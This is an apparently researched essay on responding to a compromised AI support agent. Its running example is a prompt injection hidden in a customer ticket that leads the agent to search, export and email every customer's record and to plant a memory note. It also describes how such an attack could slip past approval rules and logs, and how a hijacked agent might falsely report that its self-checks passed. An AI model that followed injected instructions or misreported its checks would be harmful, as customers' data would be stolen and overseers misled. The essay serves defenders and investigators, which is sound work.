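The main objection to stopping the agent first is that it can destroy evidence. Anthropic originally ran the agent's session, harness and sandbox together in one container, a packaged environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. A responder who killed a compromised agent built this way would lose the best record of the attack. OpenClaw keeps transcripts on disk, but a restart can lose background processes, and terminal sessions end when the gateway stops. By default, its log files are in a temporary folder that many operating systems empty on reboot.

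Stopping the agent also interrupts a service that people rely on. The retailer's customers would have to wait for human staff, and a company that has replaced most of its staff with the agent may have too few left. Starting a clean copy of the agent may not help, because the copy would read the same malicious ticket from the queue unless someone first found the ticket or paused the queue.

Taking a snapshot resolves much of the objection about evidence. NIST's 2012 guide advised taking one as soon as anyone suspects an incident, because it may help identify the cause more than most other actions at that stage. Anything administrators do later could alter the evidence. In the retailer's case, a saved context would contain the hidden text in the ticket, and a copy of the agent's memory would show whether the attacker had left a note for later sessions. A snapshot can't show what the agent would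 have tried next, though a live run might.

The snapshot has to cover more than the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists the startup prompts, plugins, tool descriptions, memory databases, search indexes and policy settings among the things investigators should record. Investigators who compare only the model's weights with a clean copy could miss the places where an attacker is most likely to hide something. For the same reason, an operator who replaces the model still has to rebuild the agent's memory and other changeable parts from a source the attacker couldn't have reached before the incident is over.

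### When to stop first

Some conditions favour stopping the agent even if it means losing evidence or interrupting a service:

- The attacker may control the host or the approval software.
- The agent has tools whose effects the operator can't reverse, such as payments, deletions or external email, and the operator can't disable those tools separately.
- No qualified reviewer is available. If every request will time out, the agent is already out of service, and leaving it running only preserves the risk that someone approves a call by mistake.
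- Credentials have leaked, and the agent can't do much work until it has new ones.

Nakash recommends choosing, before an incident, who will decide between observing and revoking, and making sure that person is available outside business hours. The runbook's severity scale rates access to customer data as high and active theft of data as critical. On that scale, the retailer should stop its agent immediately if customer records are already being stolen.

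If the retailer has only an unexplained alert, it can pause the agent while deciding what to do. Responders can copy the agent's state, replace its credentials and check that the host and approval software are sound. They can then terminate the agent, or let it resume with a person confirming every call.

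## The case for approving only the risky calls and automating the rest

If the retailer lets its agent resume, it still has to choose which calls a person reviews. A busy support agent might make thousands of routine lookups a day, and a reviewer who has just approved 300 of them may not read the next one closely. Supporters of selective approval would have the reviewer check only the few calls that can do serious damage and use fixed rules to allow or refuse the rest, even during an incident.

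Some official guidance takes this approach. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre asks responders to identify the type of incident and choose containment measures to match. If an agent seems to be abusing its tools, it says they should disable the tools or switch the agent to read-only ones, require approval for high-impact actions, and revoke or rotate its connectors' tokens. For prompt injection, the centre recommends blocking the malicious document, web address or email so the agent can't retrieve it again. It also suggests temporary guardrails, such as stricter output filtering or human approval, but doesn't specify which calls a person should approve.

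This advice takes little effort to follow, and most of the measures are easy to reverse, which the centre also asks for. But the responder must first know the type of incident. The retailer has only an unexplained alert, so it may have to apply the measures for several types at once.

### What read-only operation does

An operator can make an agent read-only by having the program that runs its tools reject every call to a tool that writes, sends or deletes, or by replacing the agent's credentials with ones that only permit reading. Replacing the credentials is stronger because the database or mail service then rejects the change itself, even if an attacker has altered the program.

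The retailer's agent could still open tickets and look up orders, but staff would have to write to customers themselves. The hidden instructions could no longer make the agent export data, send an email or save a memory note, but they could still make it load customer records into its context.

Some reads also send data out. Fetching a web page counts as a read, but the address the agent requests can contain a customer's name and phone number, and whoever runs the site will receive them. Even a read-only agent therefore needs to be blocked from requesting unfamiliar addresses.

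### Who argues against reviewing everything

Security executives made versions of this argument throughout 2026. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), published after the Black Hat security conference in August, predicted that companies would soon deploy thousands of agents. Several people who hold this view work for companies that sell agents or AI-based security, and they would benefit if customers accepted less manual review.

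Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, doesn't have such an obvious interest. Garcia oversees agents that write the company's software. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Garcia describes agents producing dozens of code changes a day, each requiring human approval. Perhaps 99% of the changes are fine, so reviewers get used to approving them and miss the one they should have questioned. Garcia's team is building other agents to pick out what a person should inspect. Garcia would still require a person wherever an agent can order or ship goods, and draws the line at "what can be unwound versus what can't."

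Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, expects people who must approve one action after another to review well at first but quickly get worse. He compares them to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop doing so after weeks of false ones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Amazon, which sells services for building agents, uses fixed rules to prohibit destructive actions, limits each agent's access and generates narrower permissions for each task. The Next Web notes that none of these measures is foolproof.

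Another argument for automation is speed. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, told a conference in March that human involvement in many defensive processes is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", and that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. Google sells AI-based security tools, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument also has less force against per-call confirmation, because each call waits for approval and an attacker working through the agent can go no faster than the reviewer.

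Speed matters much more when the attacker has a stolen token and doesn't need the agent. A system that revokes credentials automatically then has a clear advantage over one that waits for a person to respond. Many organisations may be slow to act. In a 2026 poll reported in ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here*, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

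Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, wants each agent to have its own identity, permissions limited to its immediate task and an audit trail. In *Black Hat* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, Chantzis says monitoring systems can assess an agent's attempts to gain more access "without demanding manual approval for every step." OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if customers can run them with little supervision. At the same event, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, argued that defenders need AI to keep up with attacks by agents. IANS recommends automating high-volume defensive tasks that are easy to reverse and keeping human approval for actions that could disrupt operations or cause irreversible damage.

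These comments concern everyday agents or the use of AI in defence, not an agent its operator already believes is compromised. In everyday use, almost every call a reviewer sees is harmless. During a compromise, a larger share may be hostile, and reviewers know to look for trouble, so they may stay alert longer. The incident might also last only a few days. The executives' point about attention still applies, but probably less than it does to a reviewer who approves calls all year.

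### Sorting calls by risk

A useful classification looks at a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Four properties matter most:

- **Operation.** The call may read data, write it or delete it.
- **Reversibility.** Staff can restore a changed delivery address from a backup, but they can't recall an email.
- **Destination.** Data may stay inside the company or leave it.
- **Sensitivity.** A customer's medical complaint needs more protection than a list of shop opening hours.

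The properties can conflict, so somebody has to decide which one takes priority. OpenAI's guidance for businesses recommends stronger controls as the potential impact of an action rises. ISACA describes an emerging approach in which an agent must stop and obtain a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation, such as a financial transfer, a code deployment or access to sensitive data. Access to sensitive data can be just a read, which many rule sets would allow without approval.

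Here is how the retailer might sort its agent's five calls during the incident.

| Tool call | Operation | Reversible? | Destination | Data | Possible rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| read_ticket | Read | Changes nothing | Internal | One customer's message | Run |
| search_customers | Read | Changes nothing | Internal | Personal | Run for up to five matching customers, otherwise ask a person |
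| export_records | Write | Yes, until the file leaves the company | Internal | Personal | Ask a person |
| send_email | Write | No | External | Whatever the agent includes | Run for a reply to the ticket's sender with no attachment, otherwise ask a person |
| write_memory | Write | Yes, if someone finds the note | Internal | Anything the agent has read | Refuse during the incident |

These rules would work well against the attack in the example. The program would hold the search for every customer's record until the reviewer approved it, so the reviewer would see the attack at the second call. The email to an unfamiliar address would also need approval. The agent could still answer ordinary questions about late parcels without interrupting the reviewer.

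The rules are also more consistent than a tired reviewer, because the program compares the recipient with the ticket's sender in the same way on the first email and the ten-thousandth. Filters that look for suspicious wording are weaker than these rules. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* reports that Microsoft blocked the prompts Zenity researchers had used against its Copilot Studio product. Michael Bargury of Zenity thought the problem remained, because an attacker could reword the same instructions.

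### Where the sorting fails

An attacker can get most of what they need from tool calls that only read data. SC Media also describes a Zenity demonstration with the coding assistant Cursor, which the researchers had connected to the ticket tracker Jira and set to run without a person approving each step. They used it to search for API keys, the secret strings that programs use to prove their identity. Searching files changes nothing, so a rule that requires approval only for calls with side effects would allow the search, even though harm follows when someone later uses the keys.

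Calls that are harmless separately can also add up to a theft. The retailer might let searches return up to five records because customers share surnames. If its agent handles 200 tickets a day and a hijacked run takes the full allowance each time, the agent can read

200 × 5 = 1,000

records a day without breaking the rule. A limit on the daily total would help. If 200 tickets normally involve about 200 customers, the program could allow 300 records a day and then hold every further search. An attacker content with a smaller haul could stay below that limit too.

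The email rule has a similar gap. Anyone can open a ticket, so the ticket's sender may be the attacker. A plain reply to that address satisfies the rule even if its text contains the details of five other customers. The program could check each reply against the records the agent has loaded and hold the reply if it mentions another customer, but a hijacked agent might abbreviate or encode the details.

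OpenAI advises businesses not to let untrusted content authorise consequential actions by itself. Following this advice strictly would mean holding for approval every email the support agent writes after reading a ticket. The agent reads a ticket before nearly every email, so selective approval would become full confirmation for email, its most common outgoing call.

A memory write is especially easy to misclassify. The note stays inside the company and staff can delete it, so a classification based only on destination and reversibility would probably let the write run. But the note can restart the attack in a later session. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says that decisions about memory and tool authorisation can contain an agent's vulnerabilities or amplify them. Refusing all memory writes during an incident is a crude but sensible rule, since the support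 agent can manage for a few days without new notes.

Some defenders would compare each call with the agent's usual behaviour instead of a fixed list. TechRadar's *Why self-running agents are creating the biggest security crisis of 2026* gives the example of an agent that normally queries a database to write reports. If it suddenly tries to transfer a file to an outside address, the security team should investigate. This comparison would suit an agent with a narrow internal job. The retailer's agent writes to outside addresses all day, so an outside address alone wouldn't stand out. If the attack began weeks ago, the record of normal behaviour may include the attacker's activity.

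### Automating the response with AIR

Rules can also govern what a system does after something has gone wrong. In *AIR* (Agent Incident Response), Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that detects an incident, limits the damage and repairs what it can without waiting for a person.

Each AIR rule has three parts. The trigger names the tool that activates the rule. The check describes in ordinary English what counts as an incident, and the remedy sets out what the agent should do about it. A rule for the retailer's agent might look like this:

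```
rule @instruction_saved_from_ticket
trigger write_memory
check
    the new note contains an instruction
    that came from a customer's ticket.
remediate
    delete the note, then confirm that no
    similar notes remain in memory.
end
```

AIR works through such a rule in the following order.

1. The agent chooses a call, runs it and receives the result.
2. AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool that the agent has just used.
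3. The agent examines the current state of its environment, the latest result and part of its recent history, and decides whether each rule's check describes what has happened.
4. If it finds an incident, the agent uses its own tools to carry out the remedy. It first stops the harm and then restores a safe state.
5. AIR tells the agent to abandon the original task, then has it write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

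Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave a coding agent 750 risky tasks, such as copying sensitive files or opening a hidden connection to another computer. An agent in a simulated household had 250 tasks with hazards such as fire and electric shock, and a web-browsing agent had 210 tasks with risks such as phishing and fraud. The researchers left out of the results the many tasks that produced no incident because the agent refused or failed.

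| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Average time to check | Average time to respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 in categories where repair was possible | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

When the researchers removed the written remedies and left the agent to devise its own response, the household agent's repair rate fell by about 11 percentage points, and the browser agent's fell further. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35. The checks lengthened the average safe household task from 27 seconds to 40, and the average safe browser task from 65 to 91.

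The main limitation for the retailer is that nobody could undo the harm in 18 of the 25 risk categories in the coding results, so the researchers recorded no repair rate for them. These categories, which include posting sensitive files online, account for 445 of the 567 incidents. AIR's checks run after a call has finished, so the retailer could use them to remove a memory note but not to recover an emailed customer file. To stop the email, it would still need a rule or a person to act before the call ran.

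AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own behaviour and carry out the remedy. That seems reasonable for an agent that has made a mistake, but it is a serious weakness if an attacker is steering the agent. Hidden instructions could make it report that every check had passed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning, and suggest sending cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, but a hijacked agent might report high confidence. They don't describe any test in which an attacker tried to corrupt the checks. During a compromise, an operator would do better to have a separate model or ordinary code run the checks, with credentials that the agent can't use.

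Automated repair can itself cause damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, has written about incident-response agents that repeat their repairs. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. An automatic remedy should therefore be easy to reverse and limited in how often it can run.

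### Separating proposals from permission

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a workshop paper, describes GIRA, a design for agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. One component proposes actions, and a separate gate outside the agent checks each call before it runs and decides whether to allow it. The gate can block a call or send it to a person. It can also rewrite the call as a dry run, a useful extra option that shows what the call would have done without making the change. For the retailer, a dry run of export_records could show the reviewer that the file would contain 40,000 customers.

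The evaluation of GIRA used 2,250 simulations covering five incidents and four classes of injected instructions. The injections succeeded 64% of the time against an agent with no gate and never against the full version of GIRA. With the gate, a score for how far the damage spread fell from 0.736 to 0.145, while the average number of steps the agent took to resolve an incident rose from 2.4 to 4.7.

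GIRA's results support putting a gate in front of the agent, but they come from a simulator that used a simple scripted planner instead of a language model. The researchers did this to measure the gate by itself. A real model under an attacker's influence could respond to a refusal by trying something the simulation didn't include.

### The reply from those who would confirm everything

The classification was written before the attack, and the attacker may have exploited it to get in. If the retailer's rules let the agent search customer records freely, a sensible attacker would use searches to steal the data. Many products also publish their default rules, so an attacker can learn which calls run without approval. An operator who keeps the same classification during the investigation is relying on a control that may have just failed.

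Research on automated controls partly supports this objection. When the GIRA researchers reduced the gate to policy and format checks, 4% of the injections still succeeded, through the text that tools returned. The AIR team wrote its rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, which a real defender wouldn't have. Xiao and colleagues found that one rule can cover many similar incidents, but that a different kind of risk usually needs a new rule. TechRadar's opinion article *AI agents are the new unmanaged endpoints* argues more broadly that static rules can't keep pace with agents whose behaviour changes in real time.

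Supporters of selective approval can answer that an operator can reverse its everyday default during an incident, so that the program holds every call except those on a short list that responders have checked since the alert. A tool that nobody thought about would then go to a reviewer instead of running. This version is much better for an incident, and with a short enough list it differs little from confirming every call.

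The remaining disagreement is about the calls that the rules classify as safe. Someone who favours full confirmation has to believe that a reviewer would notice something wrong with one of them. A reviewer might notice that a search is for a customer who has nothing to do with the ticket, but is less likely to see a problem with a search that returns five people with the same surname, because an agent that is working properly also runs searches like that.

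## What investigators can and cannot see while every call is confirmed

Per-call confirmation might help investigators even when the reviewer misses something, because software can record each call while it waits for approval, before it has any effect. It might also reveal more about the attack than stopping the agent, which cuts off new evidence, or restricting it, which may keep investigators from seeing the attacker's next move.

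The dispute is about observability, which is how well outsiders can reconstruct from a system's records what it did, what it tried to do, and why. Confirmation helps most in showing what the agent tried to do. It adds little to the record of what the agent did, and even less about why.

### Actions, attempts and causes

Databases, mail servers and operating systems keep their own logs of what an agent does through them. OpenAI (2026), describing how it supervises its coding agent Codex, writes that traditional security logs "mostly answer what happened", such as a file changing or a program trying to connect to the network. These logs look much the same whether or not a person approved the action.

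In normal operation, almost every call the agent proposes runs, so investigators tend to find out what an attacker wanted after the attacker has got it. But when every call needs confirmation, a request to export every customer's record can appear in the log without the export taking place.

To explain why the agent made the request, investigators need the text the model had read by then, including the ticket, any memory notes, the operator's instructions and the results of earlier calls. Refusing the request doesn't give them any of that text. When a monitoring tool flags something odd about Codex, OpenAI's AI triage agent examines the approval decisions along with the original request, the tool activity, the results and any network blocks, and security staff then review its analysis.

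Restricting an agent can also preserve evidence of attempts if the program rejects calls to a forbidden tool and logs each one. If the program instead hides the tool from the model, as GitLab's Always Deny setting does, the model will probably never propose the call, and investigators won't learn that the attacker wanted it. An operator who cares about evidence should leave the tool visible and reject the calls.

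Software can also pause and record calls without human review. Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes a log collector for the coding assistant Cursor. The collector registers for events that make Cursor pause and wait for a decision, because those events carry the most detail. One captures a shell command before it runs, and another is the only event Cursor offers for file reads. The collector immediately approves every action but still has a record of what was proposed, so much of the visibility people might credit to confirmation comes from intercepting the call. A human reviewer adds judgement and a chance to prevent harm.

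### What a refused call leaves behind

Suppose the retailer's reviewer has approved read_ticket and search_customers, and now refuses export_records. A good log record might look like this, with invented values.

```
trace_id:        support-run-0412
call_id:         call-03
proposed_at:     2026-11-30 14:22:09 UTC
tool:            export_records
arguments:       customers = all, format = csv
likely_trigger:  ticket 48213, returned by call-01
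trigger_basis:   reviewer's judgement
policy:          confirm-all, version 3
reviewer:        reviewer-17
decision:        refused
reason:          complaint concerns one parcel,
                 request covers every customer
waiting_time:    94 seconds
running_time:    none
result:          did not run, agent received a denial
```

Several of these fields appear in published designs. CoSAI lists twelve attributes for monitoring AI systems, including a trace identifier, the prompt, the model's output, the documents it retrieved and its tool calls, but none is for a human decision. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links the session, the agent's plan, the tool call and the permission the agent used. The entry also records which version of the rules authorised the call and a hash of the context behind the decision. One motivating case in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026)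 is a coding agent that deletes a production database, where investigators have to establish which call ran, which safeguard evaluated it and whether a human approved it.

A log can easily leave out the reviewer's reason for a refusal, but the refusal is hard to interpret without it. A reviewer might refuse an export because it looks like theft, because the request is unclear or because the customer already has the file. The log should also distinguish a human refusal from a timeout or an automatic rule. Otherwise, an investigator could mistake 30 unanswered requests for suspected attacks.

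Even a well-documented refusal doesn't prove an attacker was involved. An uncompromised agent can leave out a filter by mistake and request every customer's record. If the agent makes the same excessive request after reading one ticket but not after reading others, the case for an attack is much stronger.

The likely_trigger field is the hardest to fill in honestly. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could trace 64 saved actions from a simulated banking agent back to their sources. In one, the agent read a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account. The agent cited its source as "in-3", but the investigators' records didn't always include the table showing that in-3 meant the bill.

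Sonnet, one of the two models acting as investigators, found every earlier record that contained the value in question. In 28 cases, it needed the missing table to determine which record the agent had cited. It named a source without the table in 26 of those cases and was correct in 22, but all 26 answers were guesses that the evidence did not support. When the researchers supplied the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

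An agent's own explanation may also leave out the attacker. During earlier development work, Yun and colleagues ran 54 attacks on their banking agents, and four produced an incident that met their criteria. In all four, the agent didn't cite the poisoned input as a source for its first harmful action. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a reviewer shouldn't log the agent's stated reason as the cause.

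The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends linking each call's sources, arguments, outputs and later uses in a single chain. Software can do this fairly easily for an exact value. If send_email contains an outside address, a search of the trace can find the same address in the ticket. The "customers = all" argument may have no exact match, because the hidden text could say "collect the customer records" and leave the model to choose the filter. The trace can then show that the agent read the ticket before it proposed the export, but investigators still have to infer that the ticket caused the proposal.

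### What confirmation hides or distorts

A refusal can hide the rest of the attack from investigators. If the reviewer refuses the export, the agent may never propose the email, so investigators may not learn the outside address. The address might be in the hidden text, where they can find it once they know which ticket to examine. But a more careful attacker could tell the agent to fetch the address from a web page after the export succeeds.

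The reviewer could approve the export, which creates a file inside the company, and then refuse the email that contains the address. This would reveal more, but it would also leave a file of every customer's data where a compromised agent could access it. If the agent can send that file through a channel that doesn't require confirmation, such as a link in a chat reply, the retailer could expose the data it was trying to protect.

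Refusals also change the agent's behaviour. When a call is refused, an agent may try another approach because the attacker told it to, or because it is uncompromised and still trying to finish its task. Investigators should therefore label anything the agent does after a refusal as a response to that refusal, not as part of the attacker's original plan.

Waiting for a person also disrupts measurements of time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records three durations for a tool call when its tracing feature is on. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the total includes the wait for permission, while separate records cover the wait and the execution:

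total time = waiting time + running time

If a customer search normally takes two seconds and the reviewer takes 58 seconds to approve it, the total is 60 seconds, 30 times the usual. An anomaly detector trained on total time would flag almost every call. Staff might then switch off the alert and miss a search that itself ran for a minute because it was reading the whole database. The detector should use running time alone during the incident. The number of calls per hour will also fall, and the operator can't correct that by subtracting the wait.

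One approval can also cover far more activity than the reviewer sees. A shell command may start a program that starts several others, and none of them has to request approval. Claude Code doesn't pass its log-export settings to programs it launches. When tracing is on, shell commands receive an identifier that lets them add their records to the same trace, but a malicious program has no reason to use it. Investigators need operating system and network logs to see what such a program did.

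The retailer's support agent can't run shell commands, but its export tool might start a job on a separate reporting server. CoSAI recommends keeping the logs of components that interact with an AI system, such as web servers and databases. Those logs would show how many records the export job read and whether it read them more than once.

### The support agent under four responses

The following comparison assumes that the program logs the full text of every message and call, whichever response the operator chooses. In both approval cases, the reviewer approves the broad customer search and refuses the export, and the agent then gives up. If the operator instead stops the agent, they do so before it opens the malicious ticket, and they also take a snapshot.

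| Response | Calls that run | Attempts in the log | Where investigators could find the hidden text | Where they could find the outside address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | All five | All five | In the trace | In the email's arguments |
| Immediate stop | None from this ticket | None from this ticket | In the unopened ticket, or in earlier traces | In the ticket or earlier traces, if either contains it |
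| Selective approval | read_ticket and search_customers | Those two and export_records | In the trace | In the ticket's text, if the attacker put it there |
| Per-call confirmation | read_ticket and search_customers | Those two and export_records | In the trace | In the ticket's text, if the attacker put it there |

Leaving the agent alone gives investigators the most complete record but lets the attacker get the customer file. Stopping the agent immediately protects the file but can lose evidence. The amount lost depends on when the attack began. If the agent had already carried out the same theft the week before, the trace of that theft may contain all five calls and the address, so investigators would not need to watch it happen again.

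Selective approval and per-call confirmation leave almost the same evidence in this example. Per-call confirmation adds a human decision about read_ticket, but that call's arguments contain only a ticket number. The reviewer would have to read the ticket's raw text to find the hidden instructions.

The two approaches would differ more if the attacker stole five records at a time to stay within the selective rules. A reviewer who checked every search might notice that the customers had nothing to do with the tickets, and could record it. Both logs would contain the searches, so an investigator could also find the mismatch later by comparing the searches with the tickets, but by then the attacker might already have the data.

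When an attack is still unfolding and nobody has seen an earlier run, confirming every call can reveal more than stopping the agent immediately. It has little advantage over selective approval if the program also logs the calls that run automatically. If the program logs only the calls that reach a reviewer, confirming every call reveals much more, but fixing the log would take less work.

### Logs have to exist already

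Many operators build their logs on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation and how long it took. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one kind of span for a request to a model and another for running a tool. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for operations on the agent itself.

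By default, these spans leave out the content an investigator would need most. A tool span can contain the tool's name and a call identifier, but it includes the arguments and the result only if someone turns them on. Logging software also "SHOULD NOT capture" the operator's instructions or the model's input and output messages by default. With the default settings, the retailer could establish that export_records ran, but not whether it exported one customer's record or everyone's.

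A refused call may be even harder to find. The tool span describes a tool's execution, and a refused call never executes, so the proposed call might appear only in the model's output, which the default settings also omit.

The format is still changing. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June. The new repository labels them "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers there from the old page, which the project no longer maintains. Field names may change again, so an operator should record which version of the conventions each log follows.

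The conventions also lack a standard place to record the reviewer's decision. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that they have no attribute for a human approval and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. In *Proposal*, on GitHub, slovingu8688-beep suggested an event for actions that a system evaluated and deliberately did not carry out. The issue page lists the proposal as needing initial review. For now, an operator has to add fields like those in the sample record and make sure they are preserved on export to other monitoring tools.

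Claude Code comes closer to what an investigator needs, because it logs every permission decision and whether a person or a setting made it. It connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. It logs the arguments of MCP calls, truncating long ones, in a tool-result event that it produces only if the tool runs. If a reviewer refuses an MCP call, the decision event can include the names of the server and tool, but it omits the arguments.

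If the retailer's agent ran on Claude Code and its export tool used MCP, the event log could show that a reviewer refused export_records without showing that the request covered every customer. For a refused shell command, the decision event includes the command once detailed logging is on. For MCP calls, an operator could log the raw exchanges with the model, which contain the proposed call. Anthropic warns that these exchanges include the entire conversation history. Claude Code always redacts the model's extended thinking from them.

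Claude Code's detailed logging settings are off by default, as is log export in Codex. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that Codex also redacts users' prompts unless the operator chooses to include them. Turning on per-call confirmation doesn't necessarily change any of these settings, so a responder has to turn on content logging separately, before the agent's next call.

Neither step can recover details that were never logged. If an attacker has been steering the agent for three weeks and the log contains only tool names, investigators will have only tool names for that period. Old records may also disappear during the investigation. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, so a responder should suspend the deletion or copy the files elsewhere.

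The defaults are restrictive for good reasons. A full trace of the support agent would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, some of them medical, and would give an attacker another set of data to steal. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content separately and put only a reference in the span. The operator can then let investigators read the text without showing it to every engineer who uses the monitoring dashboard.

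Recording less would protect customers better, but investigators could answer fewer questions. *AgentOps Failure Observability* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, defines the minimum evidence for diagnosing an agent's failures and does not require the plain text of user content or the model's hidden reasoning. That evidence could be enough to establish that a reviewer refused an export, but someone eventually has to read the prompt to identify a prompt injection. The retailer could keep full text for a short period and extend that period during an incident. CoSAI advises organisations to set such retention objectives when they design the system.

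### Replaying a run instead of rerunning it

Investigators can't reliably fill a gap in the log by giving the model the same ticket again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can affect how its hardware does the calculations. Even a tiny difference may change a word in the model's output, which may then change a tool call.

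Yun and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to test whether a suspicious input had caused an incident. They had one suitable case, which they reran twice with the input and twice without it. The incident didn't happen in any of the four runs, so they couldn't tell whether the input was responsible.

Replay avoids the problem by using the recorded outputs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that saves what crosses each unpredictable boundary in a run, such as a model's response or a tool's result. During a replay, the agent's ordinary code runs again, but whenever it needs a model response, Chronicle supplies the saved one. In tests on six recorded failures, with simulated model responses, a full replay made no calls to a model and gave identical results 20 times. Recording added only 23 microseconds at each boundary, so speed is not a reason to avoid it.

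A faithful replay needs a very complete record. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets four conditions:

- The task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed.
- The agent's internal steps are predictable when they receive the same inputs.
- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- The replay software checks that each saved result matches the request and its position in the sequence.

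Even then, the replay doesn't reproduce network delays or clock times. If the operator didn't record how long each reviewer took, a replay can't recover it.

Hidden state can make a replay start from different conditions than the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) made 284 attempts to replay 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they restored the original runs' declared settings, 42 cases passed all their checks on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed. The gap shrank from 26 cases to four when they checked only the database and test results.

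In one pair of runs, the same call returned matching responses but made different changes to the database rows, so in an incident, matching responses in the trace don't guarantee matching effects. If the retailer needs to know what export_records put in a file, it should examine the file or the database log.

Investigators also need to choose between saved and live data. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that repeating a call after the data has changed answers a different question from using the original response. If the retailer runs search_customers again today, it learns which customers match now. The saved result shows which customers' details the agent had in its context during the attack.

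Replay therefore works well up to the point where the reviewer refused the export, which is where the record ends. To continue, investigators would need a live model and some result to give it.

### Returning simulated results

The program could falsely report that the export succeeded, instead of refusing it, and return a reference to a file of invented customers. The agent might then propose an email and reveal the outside address. The program could hold that email too and return a false confirmation, so that investigators could see whether the agent tries to save a memory note. They would see all five calls, and no real customer's data would leave.

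*Chronicle* provides most of the mechanism needed. Its cut-point replay serves some steps from the record and runs the others live. Chawla and Koul designed it to test whether a code change fixes a known failure. There seems to be no published account of investigators using simulated results during a live agent compromise, so the risks below are inferred from how the technique works.

If the simulation runs inside the live agent, the agent can mislead customers, for example by telling one that it has issued a refund when the refund was only simulated. False results can also enter the agent's memory and affect later sessions. The simulation has to cover every tool, including web requests, which can send data out in the URL.

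An attacker may be able to detect the deception. The invented customers might not match records the agent has already read, or the hidden instructions might tell the agent to export a known customer's record and check the details. The agent could then stop, or behave harmlessly for the rest of the run. Investigators who saw nothing suspicious might wrongly conclude that the attack had ended.

A simulated run is also limited as evidence. It can suggest what the agent would have done if the export had succeeded, but the agent took none of those steps in the original run. Because the model's outputs vary, investigators should repeat the simulation. If 17 of 20 runs propose an email to the same address, that address deserves immediate attention. If only one does, the address may still be worth blocking, but it is weaker evidence of how the attack usually proceeds. Investigators should label every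 record clearly so that nobody later mistakes a simulated export for a real breach.

Most of these problems are easier to manage in an isolated copy with invented data and no network access. The operator can stop the live agent, load its state from the snapshot into a copy and give the copy the suspicious ticket. This weakens the case for keeping a compromised agent in service to gather evidence, since the copy might reveal later steps that a reviewer's refusal would have hidden. The copy won't help much if investigators don't know which ticket to use, or if the attack depends on a live service they can't imitate. In those cases, confirmation on the live agent may still produce evidence that the copy can't.

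### A comparison that could settle the dispute

No public set of incident records appears to compare these responses. Researchers could start with staged attacks, because they would know exactly what the attacker had planted. They would run many copies of the same agent with the same logging, assign each copy a response at random, and give the resulting records to investigators who hadn't seen the attack. The investigators would answer the same questions for each case:

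- Which input contained the attacker's instructions?
- What data left the company, and where did it go?
- What did the agent attempt that never ran?
- Did the attacker leave anything in memory?
- Which earlier sessions did the attack affect?

The test would need two further versions. In one, software would pause and record every call but approve it automatically, as Elastic's collector does, so that researchers could measure the value of human review separately from that of interception. In the other, investigators would stop the agent and run an isolated copy with simulated results. The researchers should count lucky guesses separately from answers that the records support, as Yun and colleagues did, and report how much harm each response allowed.

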